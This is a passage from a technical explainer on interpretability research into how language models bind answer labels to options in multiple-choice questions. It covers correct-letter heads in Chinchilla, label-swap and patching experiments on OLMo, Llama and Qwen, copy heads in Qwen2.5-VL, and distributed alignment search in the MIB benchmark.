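When the labels are random letters such as O, E, B and P, the three dimensions recover a third to a half of the loss. They should be nearly useless for these letters if they encoded only the identities of A, B, C and D, and should work as well as before if they encoded only the place in the list. Lieberum and colleagues conclude that part of the code carries over to other letters and part is specific to A, B, C and D.

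The test may understate what the heads can do with new letters. SVD selected the directions along which queries and keys vary most on ordinary prompts. If a head represents the places of O, E, B and P partly along other directions, the reduced version loses information that the full head still has. The researchers acknowledge the general trade-off. Searching instead for the direction that best fits their hypothesis may find one that fits by accident. SVD is less prone to this but more likely to miss a direction that matters.

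Testing labels such as M, N, O and P could help explain the partial result, because they are unfamiliar as a set but still in alphabetical order. If the heads worked better with them than with O, E, B and P, alphabetical order would probably be helping the model represent each label's place. If they worked equally badly with both sets, the familiar letters themselves would matter more than alphabetical order. Lieberum and colleagues discuss the random letters as one case and do not make this comparison.

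### Why the numbers are hard to interpret

The number prompts differ from the others in format as well as labels. Chinchilla's tokenizer turns "(1)" into a single token, so the researchers wrote "1:" instead. They also had to replace the ending "Answer: (" with a request for the correct number. The model then split its probability among several forms of the answer, so they added up the probabilities of the bare digit, the digit with various punctuation marks and the number word, such as "one".

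Even with these adjustments, the model did badly on these prompts without any patching. A failure of the correct-letter heads here is therefore weak evidence for or against the "Nth item" hypothesis. The model may not have worked out the answer, or the content gatherers may not have passed it on. Either way, the heads would have had no useful query.

Lieberum and colleagues report, as an anecdotal finding, that the values at the number labels seemed intact but received almost no attention, which points to a fault in the match between queries and keys. A head that only matched the wrong item would still attend to one of the numbers, so near-zero attention to all of them suggests that the part of the match that separates labels from other tokens also failed. In the four-term split, that part depends on what all the label keys have in common, and the keys of "1" and "A" may have too little in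 common for it to work.

### The same directions at a smaller size

To see why random letters only partly work, the researchers compared the queries and keys from the altered prompts with the original key clusters. For each vector, they measured the angle to the direction of the cluster it should match and the length of its projection onto that direction.

In L40 H62, the angles changed little. The keys usually had a very high cosine similarity to the original clusters (1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle), and even for the queries it was mostly above 0.6. The lengths changed more. The projections were longest for ordinary prompts and for those with other separators or no opening sentence, shorter for random letters, and shortest for numbers. The vectors still pointed roughly towards the correct corner but were closer to the average.

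The invented example shows why this matters. Halve the query and all four keys, which leaves every direction as it was:

| | Original vectors | Query and keys halved |
|---|---|---|
| Score at C | 6 | 1.5 |
| Score at A, B and D | −2 | −0.5 |
| Gap between C and the others | 8 | 2 |
| Attention on C | about 0.999 | about 0.71 |

A dot product scales with the length of each vector, so halving both lengths divides the gap by four. After softmax, the head still attends most to C, but nearly 30% of its attention now goes to the wrong labels, so it also writes their letters into the output.

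Lieberum and colleagues offer two explanations for the shorter vectors. Part of the code may be tied to the letters A, B, C and D, so it is missing when the letters change. Or the model may have a single code for an item's position in a list, which works best on familiar lists because the training data contained far more lists labelled A to D than lists labelled with arbitrary letters.

It is hard to decide between these from the shape of the clusters. Suppose each key is the sum of two equally strong, orthogonal parts, one for the place in the list and one for the letter, and each part forms its own tetrahedron. On ordinary prompts the two parts always change together, so SVD finds only their sum. With random letters, the place part stays the same, but the letter part no longer matches its ordinary pattern. Within the original three dimensions, the key then points in the same direction as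 before, on average, at half the length. A single code that is half as strong for unfamiliar labels would look the same in those dimensions.

A comment under the forum post in which Lieberum and colleagues presented the study suggests why the model may not separate an option's letter from its place in the list. If the second choice always has the label B, training doesn't push the model to distinguish "look for B" from "look for the second choice". Another comment adds that a model can use several features at once, including the place in the list, the letter and the number of wrong options so far, and that there is no particular reason to expect it to settle on one clean solution.

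Shuffling the familiar labels, so that the second option might be D, can separate the letter from its position. The forum post mentions shuffling as a way to track a "line labelled B" feature, but the paper's list of prompt changes doesn't include it. Using random letters is a weaker test because it makes the labels unfamiliar as well as breaking the link between letter and position.

### Place in the list or place in the text

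The vectors could also encode token positions. For instance, the query might represent "position 110", and each label's key might represent that label's position in the prompt. On any single prompt, this would be hard to distinguish from a code for the second item.

Lieberum and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the heads find labels by token position. One is that patched attention works in their test even though the two prompts usually differ in length, which puts their labels at different positions. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the query and the keys both come from the second prompt, so a query for position 110 would still match the key at position 110. The researchers then apply only the finished attention pattern to the corresponding labels in the first prompt.

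The second reason is better. The label B might be the 40th token after a short question and the 110th after a long one. If its key encoded absolute position, B's keys would spread out across prompts, and those from long questions might overlap with D's keys from short ones. The keys form tight clusters across many questions, so they probably don't encode absolute position.

Zhou tested order against token distance more directly, on a different task. The prompts list facts, such as who eats which food, and then ask about one of them. Zhou measured how the residual stream at the final position changes when the question switches from the first fact to the second, and averaged this change over many lists. One can add the resulting vector to the model's state on a list with new names and foods.

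If the vector encodes "second fact", adding it to a question about the first person should make the model name the second person's food. In tests with lists of four facts and vectors for every change of place, Qwen2.5-7B gave the intended food in 84.1% of cases, Gemma-3-4B in 53.9% and Llama-3.1-8B in 36.2%. Random vectors of the same length produced the intended food in at most 0.01% of cases. Zhou also inserted filler text so that order and token distance no longer agreed. With the vector added, the models chose the fact at the right place in the order more often than the one at the original distance, by 72 percentage points in Qwen and by less in the other two models.

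The vector tracks facts as well as names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person named but belongs to the second fact. When the question was about someone like Carol, each of the three models had a state closer to the usual state for the second fact in at least 96% of cases.

These results make a general code for "Nth item" more plausible, because the lists have no letters it could depend on. They also place the code at the final position, where a correct-letter head would need it for its query. But Zhou studied the residual stream as a whole, in other models, and did not test any head that selects an answer label. The code also fits some models much better than others, with a fact's place in the list explaining 66% of the variation between questions in Qwen but only 29% in Gemma.

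### Separating two features in one head

Lee and colleagues have since developed a method that avoids part of the difficulty in the Chinchilla study. Their prompts list which object is in which box, such as "the jam is in box Z", and then ask which box contains the jam. A head can find the right box by matching either the position in the list (jam was the second object and Z the second box) or the word "jam".

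To isolate the code for order, they compare two sets of query-key pairs. In one, the box has the same place in the list as the object in the question. In the other, it has a different place. They multiply each query by each key in the form of a matrix (every entry of the query times every entry of the key), average these matrices within each set and subtract one average from the other:

```
C_match    = average of q kᵀ over pairs that share the feature
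C_mismatch = average of q kᵀ over pairs that do not
difference = C_match − C_mismatch
```

Anything equally common in both sets cancels out. SVD on the difference then gives the query and key directions that interact because of that one feature. A second comparison changes the object in the question to isolate the code for the word.

In Llama, as in Chinchilla, queries lined up with their matching keys along the directions for order. To test whether these directions affect attention, Lee and colleagues swapped the relevant part of the key between the correct box and another box. Swapping only the part for order or only the part for the word moved some of the attention to the other box. Swapping both moved most of it, while swapping random directions had almost no effect. So a single head can use two features at once, and an experimenter can measure them separately.

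In these prompts the box comes after its object, so the key at "Z" can contain information about jam. In multiple-choice questions an option's label comes before its content, so a correct-letter head cannot use the second kind of match at the label. The method could still separate order from letter identity in such a head if the prompts vary the two independently. The researcher must also name the features in advance, so the method would not reveal a feature that nobody had thought of.

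### Why the values do not carry over to new labels

On ordinary prompts, the values of the correct-letter heads can also be reduced to three components, which hold 80–90% of the variance and keep the heads' direct effects almost the same. With other labels, the reduced values perform badly.

This is expected given what the values do. A query and a key only need to match on which item to select, so in principle they can use the same code for any set of labels. The value, however, must carry the identity of a particular token. Lieberum and colleagues built the three components from the values of A, B, C and D. The value at a label O needs a component that raises the logit for O, and that component would lie within the space of the other four letters only by coincidence.

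For this reason, they left the values at full size when they changed the labels. The experiments with random letters and numbers therefore test a reduced version of the heads' attention without restricting what the heads can write.

Lieberum and colleagues suggest that correct-letter heads may be unable to raise the logits of some other labels. A head's value and output matrices together have a rank of only 128, so everything the head writes lies within 128 dimensions of a much larger residual stream. If so, a correct-letter head could attend to the right label in an unfamiliar list and still fail to raise its logit.

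### The heads as a short program

Lieberum and colleagues also tried to describe the correct-letter heads as a readable computer program. In words, their pseudocode runs as follows.

1. Get an item number from every position in the prompt. These are the keys.
2. Get the correct item's number from the final position. This is the query.
3. Find the position whose item number matches the correct one best.
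4. Look up which token stands at that position, using the values.
5. Increase the logit of that token, using the output matrix.

As the researchers admit, this is essentially the standard attention mechanism with descriptive names for its parts. The names are all it adds, and they are only roughly right.

The second label's key points in a similar direction whether the label is B, X or 2, but it is shorter for random letters such as X and shorter still for numbers. The name for the keys, "item_nums", is therefore misleading, because it suggests that all three labels produce the same key. The name for the query, "correct_item_num", has the same problem.

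The word "number" may also be too strong. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, trained a linear method to predict the places of listed items from the activations of Llama 3 8B. The method worked whether they numbered the places 1, 2, 3 and 4, used 1, 3, 9 and 27, or used an irregular series such as 1, 5, 30 and 100. They conclude that the activations encode the order of the items, not their exact numbers. For Chinchilla's keys, a successful linear prediction would be weak evidence even of order. A linear function can assign any four values to the corners of a tetrahedron, including 3, 1, 4 and 2, so reading a "2" from the key of B would not show that the model represents the number 2 or the order of the options.

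The pseudocode also differs from the head in its third step, where it picks the single best match. The head instead spreads its attention according to the scores. In the invented example, C is the best match both before and after halving the vectors, so the program would return the same answer with the same strength, but the head's actual attention on C would fall from 0.999 to 0.71. The program leaves out the length of the vectors, which is the property that changes most between familiar and unfamiliar labels.

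Similarly, "token_identities" implies that the head can copy whatever token it attends to. The experiments support this only for A, B, C and D, and the limited rank of the head's matrices is a reason to doubt that it holds for every token.

Lieberum and colleagues do not think better names would solve the problem, because a precise account would have to list which changes of label, layout and wording each feature tolerates, and by how much. That list would make the code hard to read. They suggest that such programs may be adequate for a coarse account of how a whole circuit works, but that a detailed account probably has to describe the vectors and matrices themselves.

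Even the lengths and directions of individual keys are not enough to predict the attention, because softmax depends on the differences between scores. If a change of labels shifted all four keys by the same vector, the division of attention among them would stay the same, but it might change if only two keys shifted. The researchers mention a list labelled 1, 2, C and D as a case where this could matter, though they did not test it. The program would find the correct item every time, but if the digits received as little attention as they did in the number prompts, the head might attend to C or D even when the first option was correct.

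## OLMo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen: answering with unfamiliar labels

Chinchilla's correct-letter heads worked only partly with random letters, and the model answered so badly with numbers that its heads had little chance of working. To study how a model handles unfamiliar labels, researchers need one that still answers correctly with them. Wiegreffe and colleagues examined OLMo 0724 7B Instruct from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 1.5B. All three have public weights, so other groups can repeat the experiments.

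### Twelve versions of each question

They used 1,000 questions from MMLU and 1,000 from HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the best way to complete a sentence. The question about yellow corn comes from their third task, Copying Colors from Context, which has 105 test questions. Each one states its own answer, so the model needs no outside knowledge. In the main experiments, three solved examples come before each question.

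Each question appears in 12 versions. The correct content takes each of the four places in the list, and the labels are A/B/C/D, Q/Z/R/X or 1/2/3/4. With the second set, the options of the planet question would look like this:

```
(Q) Venus
(Z) Mercury
(R) Mars
(X) Jupiter
```

The pattern of a model's errors over such versions helps to locate the problem:

| Pattern of answers | Likely problem |
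|---|---|
| The same wrong content in every version | Knowledge |
| The same place in the list in every version | Binding, with a preference for that place |
| Correct with A/B/C/D, wrong with Q/Z/R/X | Binding to unfamiliar labels |
| Writes the right colour when asked for a word, but picks the wrong label | Binding |

Changing the labels to Q/Z/R/X distinguishes a preference for the second position from a preference for the letter B, because only the positional preference can remain once B is no longer a label.

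The last row of the table depends on a control from an earlier version of the study, which used older OLMo and Llama models and only two options per question. Wiegreffe and colleagues asked those models to name the colour without giving them any options. After three solved examples, every model wrote the right colour every time, so a model that chose the wrong letter must have failed at the multiple-choice format.

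A model may already associate bananas with yellow, so Wong and colleagues replaced the name of each object in the colour task with "this object". They also note that the correct option is the one whose colour appears in the question, so a signal that seems to mark the correct option might only mark a colour mentioned earlier. Neither point matters much for testing whether a model can find the right label, but the second makes the task a poor guide to how a model determines which answer is correct in harder questions.

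### Reading the layers in between

To follow an answer as it forms, Wiegreffe and colleagues used vocabulary projection, also known as the logit lens. It treats the residual stream after an intermediate layer as if it were the model's final state:

```
logits after layer ℓ = W_U · norm(x_ℓ(t))
```

Here x_ℓ(t) is the residual stream at the final position after layer ℓ, and norm is the model's final normalisation. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary, as though the model had stopped at that layer. The direct effect described earlier applies the same matrix to the output of one component, so vocabulary projection can show either the running total or a single component's contribution.

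A middle layer may hold the answer in a form that W_U does not map to any letter. The projection would miss it, so low scores in early layers are uninformative. A high score does not prove that a layer's output is important either, because a later layer may overwrite it.

Activation patching covers part of this gap because it can detect information that the projection misses. Wiegreffe and colleagues patch the final position's residual stream, one layer at a time, between two versions of a question whose correct labels differ. The model must answer both versions correctly, so the results describe successful binding and provide little evidence about failures.

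In the earlier experiments on OLMo-7B-SFT, patching identified layer 21 as the decisive one, but the answer letters did not get noticeable probabilities in the projection until layer 23. The model did not clearly prefer one letter over the other until about layer 30. When it had to write the colour as a word, the word was already visible at layer 22. Naming the label seems to need some processing beyond what it takes to produce the content, although a one-layer difference in when the tokens first appear is weak evidence for this.

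### Layer 24 and the heads after it

Patching the newer OLMo model indicates that from layer 24 of 32 onward, the state at the final position largely determines which option the model will choose. Later layers raise the score of that option's label. The important layers are much the same for MMLU, HellaSwag and the colour task, as one would expect if the model used the same mechanism to name an answer however it had found it.

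To find which components caused the effect, the researchers patched the attention and MLP outputs separately, and then the individual heads. Layer 24's effect comes from attention, and largely from a single head. Across the layers that matter, one to four of the 32 heads in each layer account for the effect on the labels, so the mechanism is sparse, as it was in Chinchilla.

It is less clear how closely these heads resemble Chinchilla's correct-letter heads. Wiegreffe and colleagues identify them by what they contribute at the final position rather than by where they attend, so the head in layer 24 could instead be a content gatherer.

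The earlier version of the study sorted components by what they wrote. On HellaSwag, OLMo-7B-SFT had 13 components that clearly favoured one of the two letters:

| Behaviour | Number of components |
|---|---|
| Favours A whichever letter the model chooses, but less strongly when it chooses B | 3 |
| Favours B whichever letter the model chooses, but less strongly when it chooses A | 4 |
| Favours whichever letter the model chooses | 3 |
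| Active only when the model chooses B | 3 |

Wiegreffe and colleagues compare the components in the third row to correct-letter heads. The other rows may help explain Chinchilla's single-letter heads. A component that always pushes towards B, but pushes harder when B is correct, could still have a high average effect on the correct letter. OLMo-7B-SFT contains such components, which makes it more plausible that Chinchilla does too.

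The same experiments show that the name "correct-letter head" is slightly too strong. When the researchers separated right answers from wrong ones, the patterns in the projection and patching results followed the letter the model was about to give, whether or not it was correct. These components help express the model's choice but contain no visible sign of whether it is right.

### Letters that are not in the prompt

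When the labels are Q, Z, R and X, the projection in the middle layers of OLMo and Qwen gives higher scores to A, B, C and D than to the actual labels. The models then switch abruptly to the actual labels, OLMo at layer 29 and Qwen at layer 23. Neither model favors A, B, C and D first when the labels are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe the switch only for OLMo and Qwen, so it is not a necessary step in answering with unusual labels, and Llama 3.1 presumably answers without it.

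The solved examples use the same labels as the question, so Q/Z/R/X have already appeared several times by the final position, and lack of warning cannot explain the detour. The rarity of the letters cannot be the whole explanation either. In the earlier version of the study, the two options were labelled C and D, which are common answer letters but don't usually label the first two options. OLMo-7B-SFT first favoured A and B, then changed to C and D at layer 30. Llama 2 13B Chat favoured C and D from the start.

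Wiegreffe and colleagues conjecture that layer 24 in OLMo carries the position of the correct option and layer 29 carries its symbol. On this account, the model first represents something like "second option". Because the second option is nearly always B in the training data, the vector for "second" may lie close to the one that raises the logit of B. The projection would then show B even though the model does not go on to output it. Later heads would use the position to look up the label there, in this case Z.

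Raised scores for all four of A, B, C and D might only mean that the model has recognised a multiple-choice question and expects a letter. The conjecture requires the letter in the correct option's place to score higher than the other three. Numbered lists are also hard to reconcile with the conjecture, because if layer 24 held the same "second option" vector whatever the labels, the projection should show B for a numbered list too. Perhaps the vector for "second" is also close to the digit 2, and some other signal suppresses the letters in a numbered list. Or the state at layer 24 may already depend on the kind of label, in which case it does not encode position alone.

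A patch between label sets could refute the conjecture. Take the planet question with the labels Q/Z/R/X and Mercury in third place, so that the answer is R. Copy the state of the final position after layer 24 into a run with the labels A/B/C/D and Mercury in second place, where the answer is B. Each possible content of that state predicts a different result:

| What the state after layer 24 carries | Expected answer after the patch |
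|---|---|
| The position, "third option" | C |
| The label, R | R |
| The content, "Mercury" | B |

An answer of R would refute the claim that the label is added later, and an answer of B would suggest that the model has not yet determined the position. The same patch after layer 29 should produce R, because the state should contain the label by then. If it still produced C, the model would not be choosing the symbol at layer 29.

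The earlier experiments with C and D included a patch of this type. Inserting states from prompts labeled C and D into prompts labeled A and B narrowed the gap between A and B when the states came from layers 21 to 29. The model did not change to C until layer 30. This late change fits the conjecture well. The narrowing fits less well, because a state that fully specified the position should either preserve the preference or reverse it, depending on whether the two prompts had their correct options in the same place. The narrowing could also come from averaging over questions on which the patch worked to different degrees. Later experiments test the conjecture more directly by swapping position and letter separately.

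### A decision before the final position?

All these measurements come from the final position, and Wong and colleagues point out that measuring only there may miss a decision the model made earlier in the prompt. They trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to predict the correct option from the residual stream at several positions after the list of options. They did this for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using training questions from ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

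They then shuffled the letters A to D among the options without moving the contents, and retested the probes without retraining them. At the line break after the last option, the probes still identified the position of the correct content but not its new letter. Near the final bracket, the results were reversed. Both models therefore seem to represent the answer's position first and its letter later, the order Wiegreffe and colleagues proposed for OLMo's layers.

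If OLMo works in the same way, the choice may already exist at an earlier token, and attention may bring it to the final position at layer 24. But Wong and colleagues also tried replacing only the part of the residual stream that the probes read, using its value from another version of the question. This had almost no effect on the answer at the line break after the last option, but a strong effect at the final bracket. So a probe can find the early signal, but the model may not use it. Its heads could collect the same information from the ends of the individual options, as Chinchilla's content gatherers appear to do, and then patching the line break alone would make little difference.

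Llama and Qwen also differed in how they represent the labels. After the shuffle, Llama's states at the label positions were still arranged mainly by place in the list. Qwen's arrangement changed considerably, which suggests that it mixes place with alphabetical order. The claim that models encode "the second option" separately from "B" may therefore be true of one model family but only partly true of another.

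### When a 7B model learns the format

Ai2 publishes intermediate checkpoints of its models, so Wiegreffe and colleagues could also check when the skill appears. On the colour task, the base version of OLMo 0724 7B learns the format between steps 80,000 and 100,000 of about 652,000, or 12% to 15% of the way through training. The differences between the logits of the answer labels continue to grow long afterwards, so the model favours its chosen label more strongly.

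OLMo 1.7 7B, an earlier OLMo model of the same size, answered B on 99.5% of the colour questions after 350 billion tokens of training, although it could write the colour correctly every time. After a trillion tokens, it chose the right letter on nearly all of them. The earlier checkpoint gave high scores to the answer letters but could not choose correctly between A and B, so the model had learned that an answer letter should come next before it learned how to pick one.

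These results suggest that the skill does not require a very large model, even though only the largest Chinchilla model could do the task. A 7B model goes from failing to succeeding with no change in size, and Qwen succeeds with 1.5 billion parameters, less than a fortieth of that Chinchilla model's count. Size may still affect how soon a model learns the format, but size alone cannot determine whether it succeeds.

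The training data probably matter a good deal. Wiegreffe and colleagues note that multiple-choice questions made up 0.01% of the training data for OLMo 1.7, and link this to its better results on MMLU. In its announcement of the model, *OLMo 1.7–7B* (2024), Ai2 reports a score of 52 on MMLU, 24 points more than the previous model of the same size, and credits better data, a new two-stage training procedure and changes to the architecture. A gain on MMLU can come from knowledge as well as familiarity with the format, so the 24 points do not measure how much the multiple-choice questions contributed. Measuring that would require two training runs that differ only in those questions.

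Evaluation practice still reflects the older experience. *OLMES* (2024), a standard for testing language models, observes that answering with a label is not natural for a model trained only to predict the next token. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a later OLMo generation, explains that the standard lets evaluators compare smaller base models, which need the cloze method, with larger ones that can use labels. Evaluators test both formats and keep the better score. This is a sensible precaution for a model that might not be able to use labels yet, but the OLMo checkpoints show that too little training can be the reason as easily as small size.

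### Copy heads and label sets in Qwen2.5-VL

Even a model that has learned the format can do better with some labels than with others. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tested seven models that answer questions about images. They created 48 formats by varying the labels, the punctuation after each label and the separator between options, and they rotated the options to cancel out preferences for a place in the list. Changing the format often changed which model came out ahead.

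One cause is that some tokenizers merge "(A" into a single token, so the bare letter A never appears in the prompt and a head has no plain label to copy. In formats where this happens, Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell by 18.3% on average, while Qwen2.5-VL's rose by 0.9%. The input vectors of the merged tokens differ from those of the bare letters about as much in Qwen2.5-VL as in Qwen2-VL, so the newer model must recover the letter later, perhaps with MLPs at the label positions, as in Chinchilla.

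Rosenthal and colleagues ran the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL with uppercase letters, lowercase letters, numbers and Roman numerals as answer labels. They measured each head's attention to every label from the position where the model gives its answer, then subtracted the second-highest value from the highest. If a head gives one label 0.7 of its attention and the next 0.1, this margin is 0.6. They listed the ten heads with the largest average margins for each label set. Four heads, one each in layers 14, 17, 20 and 24, were on all four lists, and the researchers call them "copy" heads.

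On V*Bench, a test of fine visual detail, the combined margin of these heads varied with the labels, and so did accuracy:

| Labels | Attention margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lowercase letters | 0.651 | 80.10% |
| Uppercase letters | 0.648 | 79.58% |
| Greek letter names | 0.620 | 76.69% |
| Numbers | 0.543 | 75.45% |
| Roman numerals | 0.499 | 74.34% |

The correlation is 0.934 across only five label sets, and 0.930 across only four on a second dataset, A-OKVQA. Much of the pattern is a difference between letters and numerals. The margin also does not depend on which option is correct, so a head that strongly favors the wrong label scores as well as one that strongly favors the right label.

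The Greek labels are words such as "alpha" and "beta", which the researchers chose because they rarely label options in training data. Qwen2.5-VL did better with them than with numbers. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that familiarity cannot fully explain why some labels work better, and say that the Greek names beat numbers in both models they tested. But in their own results, the other model, Phi-4, averaged slightly lower with Greek names (70.9%) than with numbers (71.6%). Qwen2.5-VL did much worse with other words, averaging 65.3% with compass directions and 60.8% with nouns such as "key" and "desk". The nouns may have done worse because, unlike Greek letter names, they have no fixed order, which would matter if the model finds options by their place in a list. Another possible reason is that the nouns name things that might appear in a picture, which could confuse the model.

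Rosenthal and colleagues measured where the copy heads attend but not what they write, so the heads have been shown to meet only half of the definition of a correct-letter head. The selection also favours heads that work with every label set, so it would miss a head that specialises in numbers. The researchers did not intervene on the heads, so weaker attention might be a cause or a symptom of the errors. Shorter queries and keys, as in Chinchilla, could weaken the attention, but so could uncertainty about the answer itself. One could test this by giving the copy heads their attention pattern from an uppercase prompt while the model answers the same question with numbers. Accuracy should rise if the errors came from poor selection of the label.

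## Separating the answer's position from its letter by swapping internal states

When the labels run from A to D, the second option is always B, so an internal state that encodes the answer could hold either its position or its letter. To separate the two, a researcher can write two prompts whose answers differ in both position and letter, then copy part of the model's internal state from one run into the other.

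```
Prompt 1                                Prompt 2
Which planet is closest to the Sun?     Which planet is the Red Planet?
(R) Venus                               (G) Jupiter
(T) Mercury                             (P) Venus
(H) Mars                                (N) Mercury
(W) Jupiter                             (K) Mars
Answer: (                               Answer: (
```

The answer to prompt 1 is second in the list and has the label T. The answer to prompt 2 is fourth and has the label K. The researcher patches part of the final position's residual stream, as it stands after some layer, from prompt 2 into prompt 1. The new answer depends on what the inserted part holds:

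| What the inserted part holds | Answer to prompt 1 after the swap |
|---|---|
| The position, "fourth" | W |
| The letter, K | K |
| The content, "Mars" | H |
| Nothing that affects the answer | T |

The inserted part is usually a subspace, meaning the part of the state that lies along a chosen set of directions. If h1 and h2 are the states from the two prompts and P projects a vector onto the subspace, the new state is:

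```
h_new = h1 + P (h2 − h1)
```

The state keeps everything from prompt 1 except along the chosen directions. If P covers every direction, h2 replaces h1. After the last layer, a full replacement must produce K, because the model computes its output from that state alone. Only swaps at earlier layers or in small subspaces are informative.

### Position and letter in three models

In *MIB* (the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used swaps like this to compare methods for finding variables inside language models. They hypothesised that a model answers a multiple-choice question by first working out the position of the correct option, then looking up the label there. They tested this on an enlarged version of Wiegreffe and colleagues' colour task and on ARC-Easy.

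The researchers tested Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and, for the colour task only, Qwen-2.5 0.5B. They left out GPT-2 small because it answered only 6% of the colour questions correctly. All three models scored 94% or more on the colour task with the labels 1 to 4. With random letters, accuracy fell to 90% for Llama, 70% for Gemma and 52% for Qwen. The researchers kept only pairs of prompts in which the model answered both correctly, so the results describe only correct answers.

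Each question came with three kinds of second prompt. In one example, the correct option is "pink", the color of salmon, and it is listed fourth, so the original answer is D.

| Second prompt | Its own answer | Swap carries position | Swap carries letter | Swap does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pink" moves to third place | C | C | C | D |
| The labels become E, Z, F, L | L | D | L | D |
| Both changes | F | C | F | D |

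Only the combined change, in the bottom row, gives three different predictions. The published scores are inflated because they average over all three kinds of prompt. For position, a swap that does nothing scores 33% by getting the middle row right, and a swap that carries only the letter scores the same by getting the top row right. Even a swap that scores 67% could fail every time in the bottom row.

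Mueller and colleagues swapped states at the final position and at the correct option's label, layer by layer, and compared five ways of choosing what to swap:

- the whole state;
- a selection of its individual dimensions;
- a selection of its principal components, the directions along which the states vary most;
- a selection of features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that breaks a state down into many features, of which only a few are active at once;
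- a subspace found by distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains the directions themselves so that the swap produces the predicted answer.

For the three kinds of selection, a training procedure picks the dimensions, components or features that make the swap work best. DAS is the only method that also builds its directions for the purpose. The scores for position on the colour task were as follows, with the best layer first and the average over layers in brackets:

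| What was swapped | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 77% (44%) | 68% (46%) | 99% (49%) |
| Selected dimensions | 84% (63%) | 73% (66%) | 99% (60%) |
| Selected principal components | 81% (52%) | 74% (53%) | 100% (54%) |
| Selected SAE features | 65% (51%) | 65% (58%) | not reported |
| DAS subspace | 93% (77%) | 91% (77%) | 100% (78%) |

The SAE scores fall just below the 67% that a method could reach without passing the decisive test. DAS clearly does better. To average 91% in Llama, it must have succeeded in at least about 73% of the combined cases, even if it was always right in the top two rows. On ARC-Easy, DAS scored 88% for Gemma and 84% for Llama at the best layer, so it must have succeeded in at least 64% and 52% of the combined cases, respectively. A position code therefore exists for real science questions too, but the evidence is weaker.

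Qwen's 99% for the whole state may be the most convincing result in the table, because this swap involves no training. At some layer, Qwen's complete state at one of the two tested positions carries the place of the answer and almost nothing about its letter. Wiegreffe and colleagues conjectured the same about layer 24 of OLMo, a different and much larger model. The 99% rests on few examples, because the public test set has only 50 colour questions and Qwen could answer about half of them with random letters.

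The design also has a gap, because in the benchmark's examples the prompt that receives the swap always has the labels A to D. OLMo's middle layers favoured A to D even when the labels were Q, Z, R and X, so a state meaning "third" might lead the model to answer C without looking up the third label. Swapping in the opposite direction, into a prompt labelled E, Z, F and L, would rule this out, because the model could reach F only by finding it in the list.

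### Swaps at the label

DAS scored even higher for the letter than for position. On the colour task, it reached 95% to 100% at the best layer, and the average over layers was 94% or 95% in Gemma and Llama. For the averages to be that high, swaps must also succeed in early layers, where the final token has not yet received information about the options. Those early successes must therefore come from swaps at the label.

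Suppose the swap gives the label D the letter code of an L from another prompt, and the model then answers L. This result has two possible explanations. A later head could copy the letter from the label, as correct-letter heads do. The tokens after the label can also pick up its letter, so a head could instead copy it from the end of the option.

In Gemma, DAS found the answer's position first at the correct option's label, in the middle layers, and then at the final position. The causal mask prevents a label from holding the information that its option is correct, but the label can hold its own place in the list. The content after the label may copy that place, and a content gatherer may pass it on, though Mueller and colleagues did not trace this route. If so, changing "second" to "fourth" at the label could make the final position attend to the fourth option.

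### What a trained subspace can get wrong

A successful position swap shows that the inserted directions can make the rest of the model behave as if the answer were elsewhere in the list. It doesn't explain how the model found the position. It also doesn't show that the model normally relies on these directions, because the training rewards any directions that produce the right output.

Mueller and colleagues gave DAS a lot of freedom. For position, they let it use 16 dimensions. Llama's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so this meant fitting about 65,000 numbers to roughly 300 pairs of prompts. Four positions need at most three dimensions, as with Chinchilla's keys, so the other 13 can hold something else. For the letter, they let DAS use half of the residual stream, which barely narrows down where the letter is represented.

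Testing on new questions helps detect a subspace that works only on the training prompts. It is less useful for detecting one that relies on a pattern found throughout the dataset, because the new colour questions follow the same template. Reporting the best of many layers also raises the score.

A result from the benchmark's arithmetic task shows how a swap can mislead. Mueller and colleagues looked for a variable that records whether the units digits of a sum produce a carry. For example, 17 + 25 = 42 has a carry and 11 + 21 = 32 does not. A swap that changes the answer from 42 to 32 might have transferred "no carry", but it could also have transferred "the tens digit is 3". DAS seemed to find the carry variable in Llama when tested on pairs that differed only in the carry, but it failed completely on random pairs, where the two explanations predict different answers.

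Changing the position and labels together serves the same purpose as the random pairs in the multiple-choice test. It rules out the letter as an explanation, but not every alternative. In the salmon example, the correct colour stays the same, so a swap that transfers the content gives the same answer as one that has no effect.

The carry result is also mildly reassuring because it shows that DAS does not succeed for every variable a researcher tests. In Gemma, its best score for the carry was 35%, about chance level. Together with the untrained swap in Qwen, this makes it unlikely that overfitting explains the whole position result. More flexible methods will need more of these checks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report on a competition based on the benchmark, describes substantial improvements from non-linear methods, which can fit more complicated patterns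 than DAS.

### How models link the items in a list

Matching letters to answers in a multiple-choice question is a special case of tracking which things in a text go together. For example, if Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, a model has to match each person to the right country. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model adds a matching tag, called a binding ID, to the states of both members of a pair, and then finds Bob's country by looking for the one with Bob's tag.

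In LLaMA 30B, they estimated the change of tag by averaging the states of many countries in second place and subtracting the average for first place. Adding this vector to France's state and subtracting it from Thailand's made the model exchange the two, as expected. The share of answers that followed the original text fell from at least 99% to between 0% and 3%. When they also exchanged the names' tags, the tags of names and countries matched again and accuracy returned to 97% or more. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

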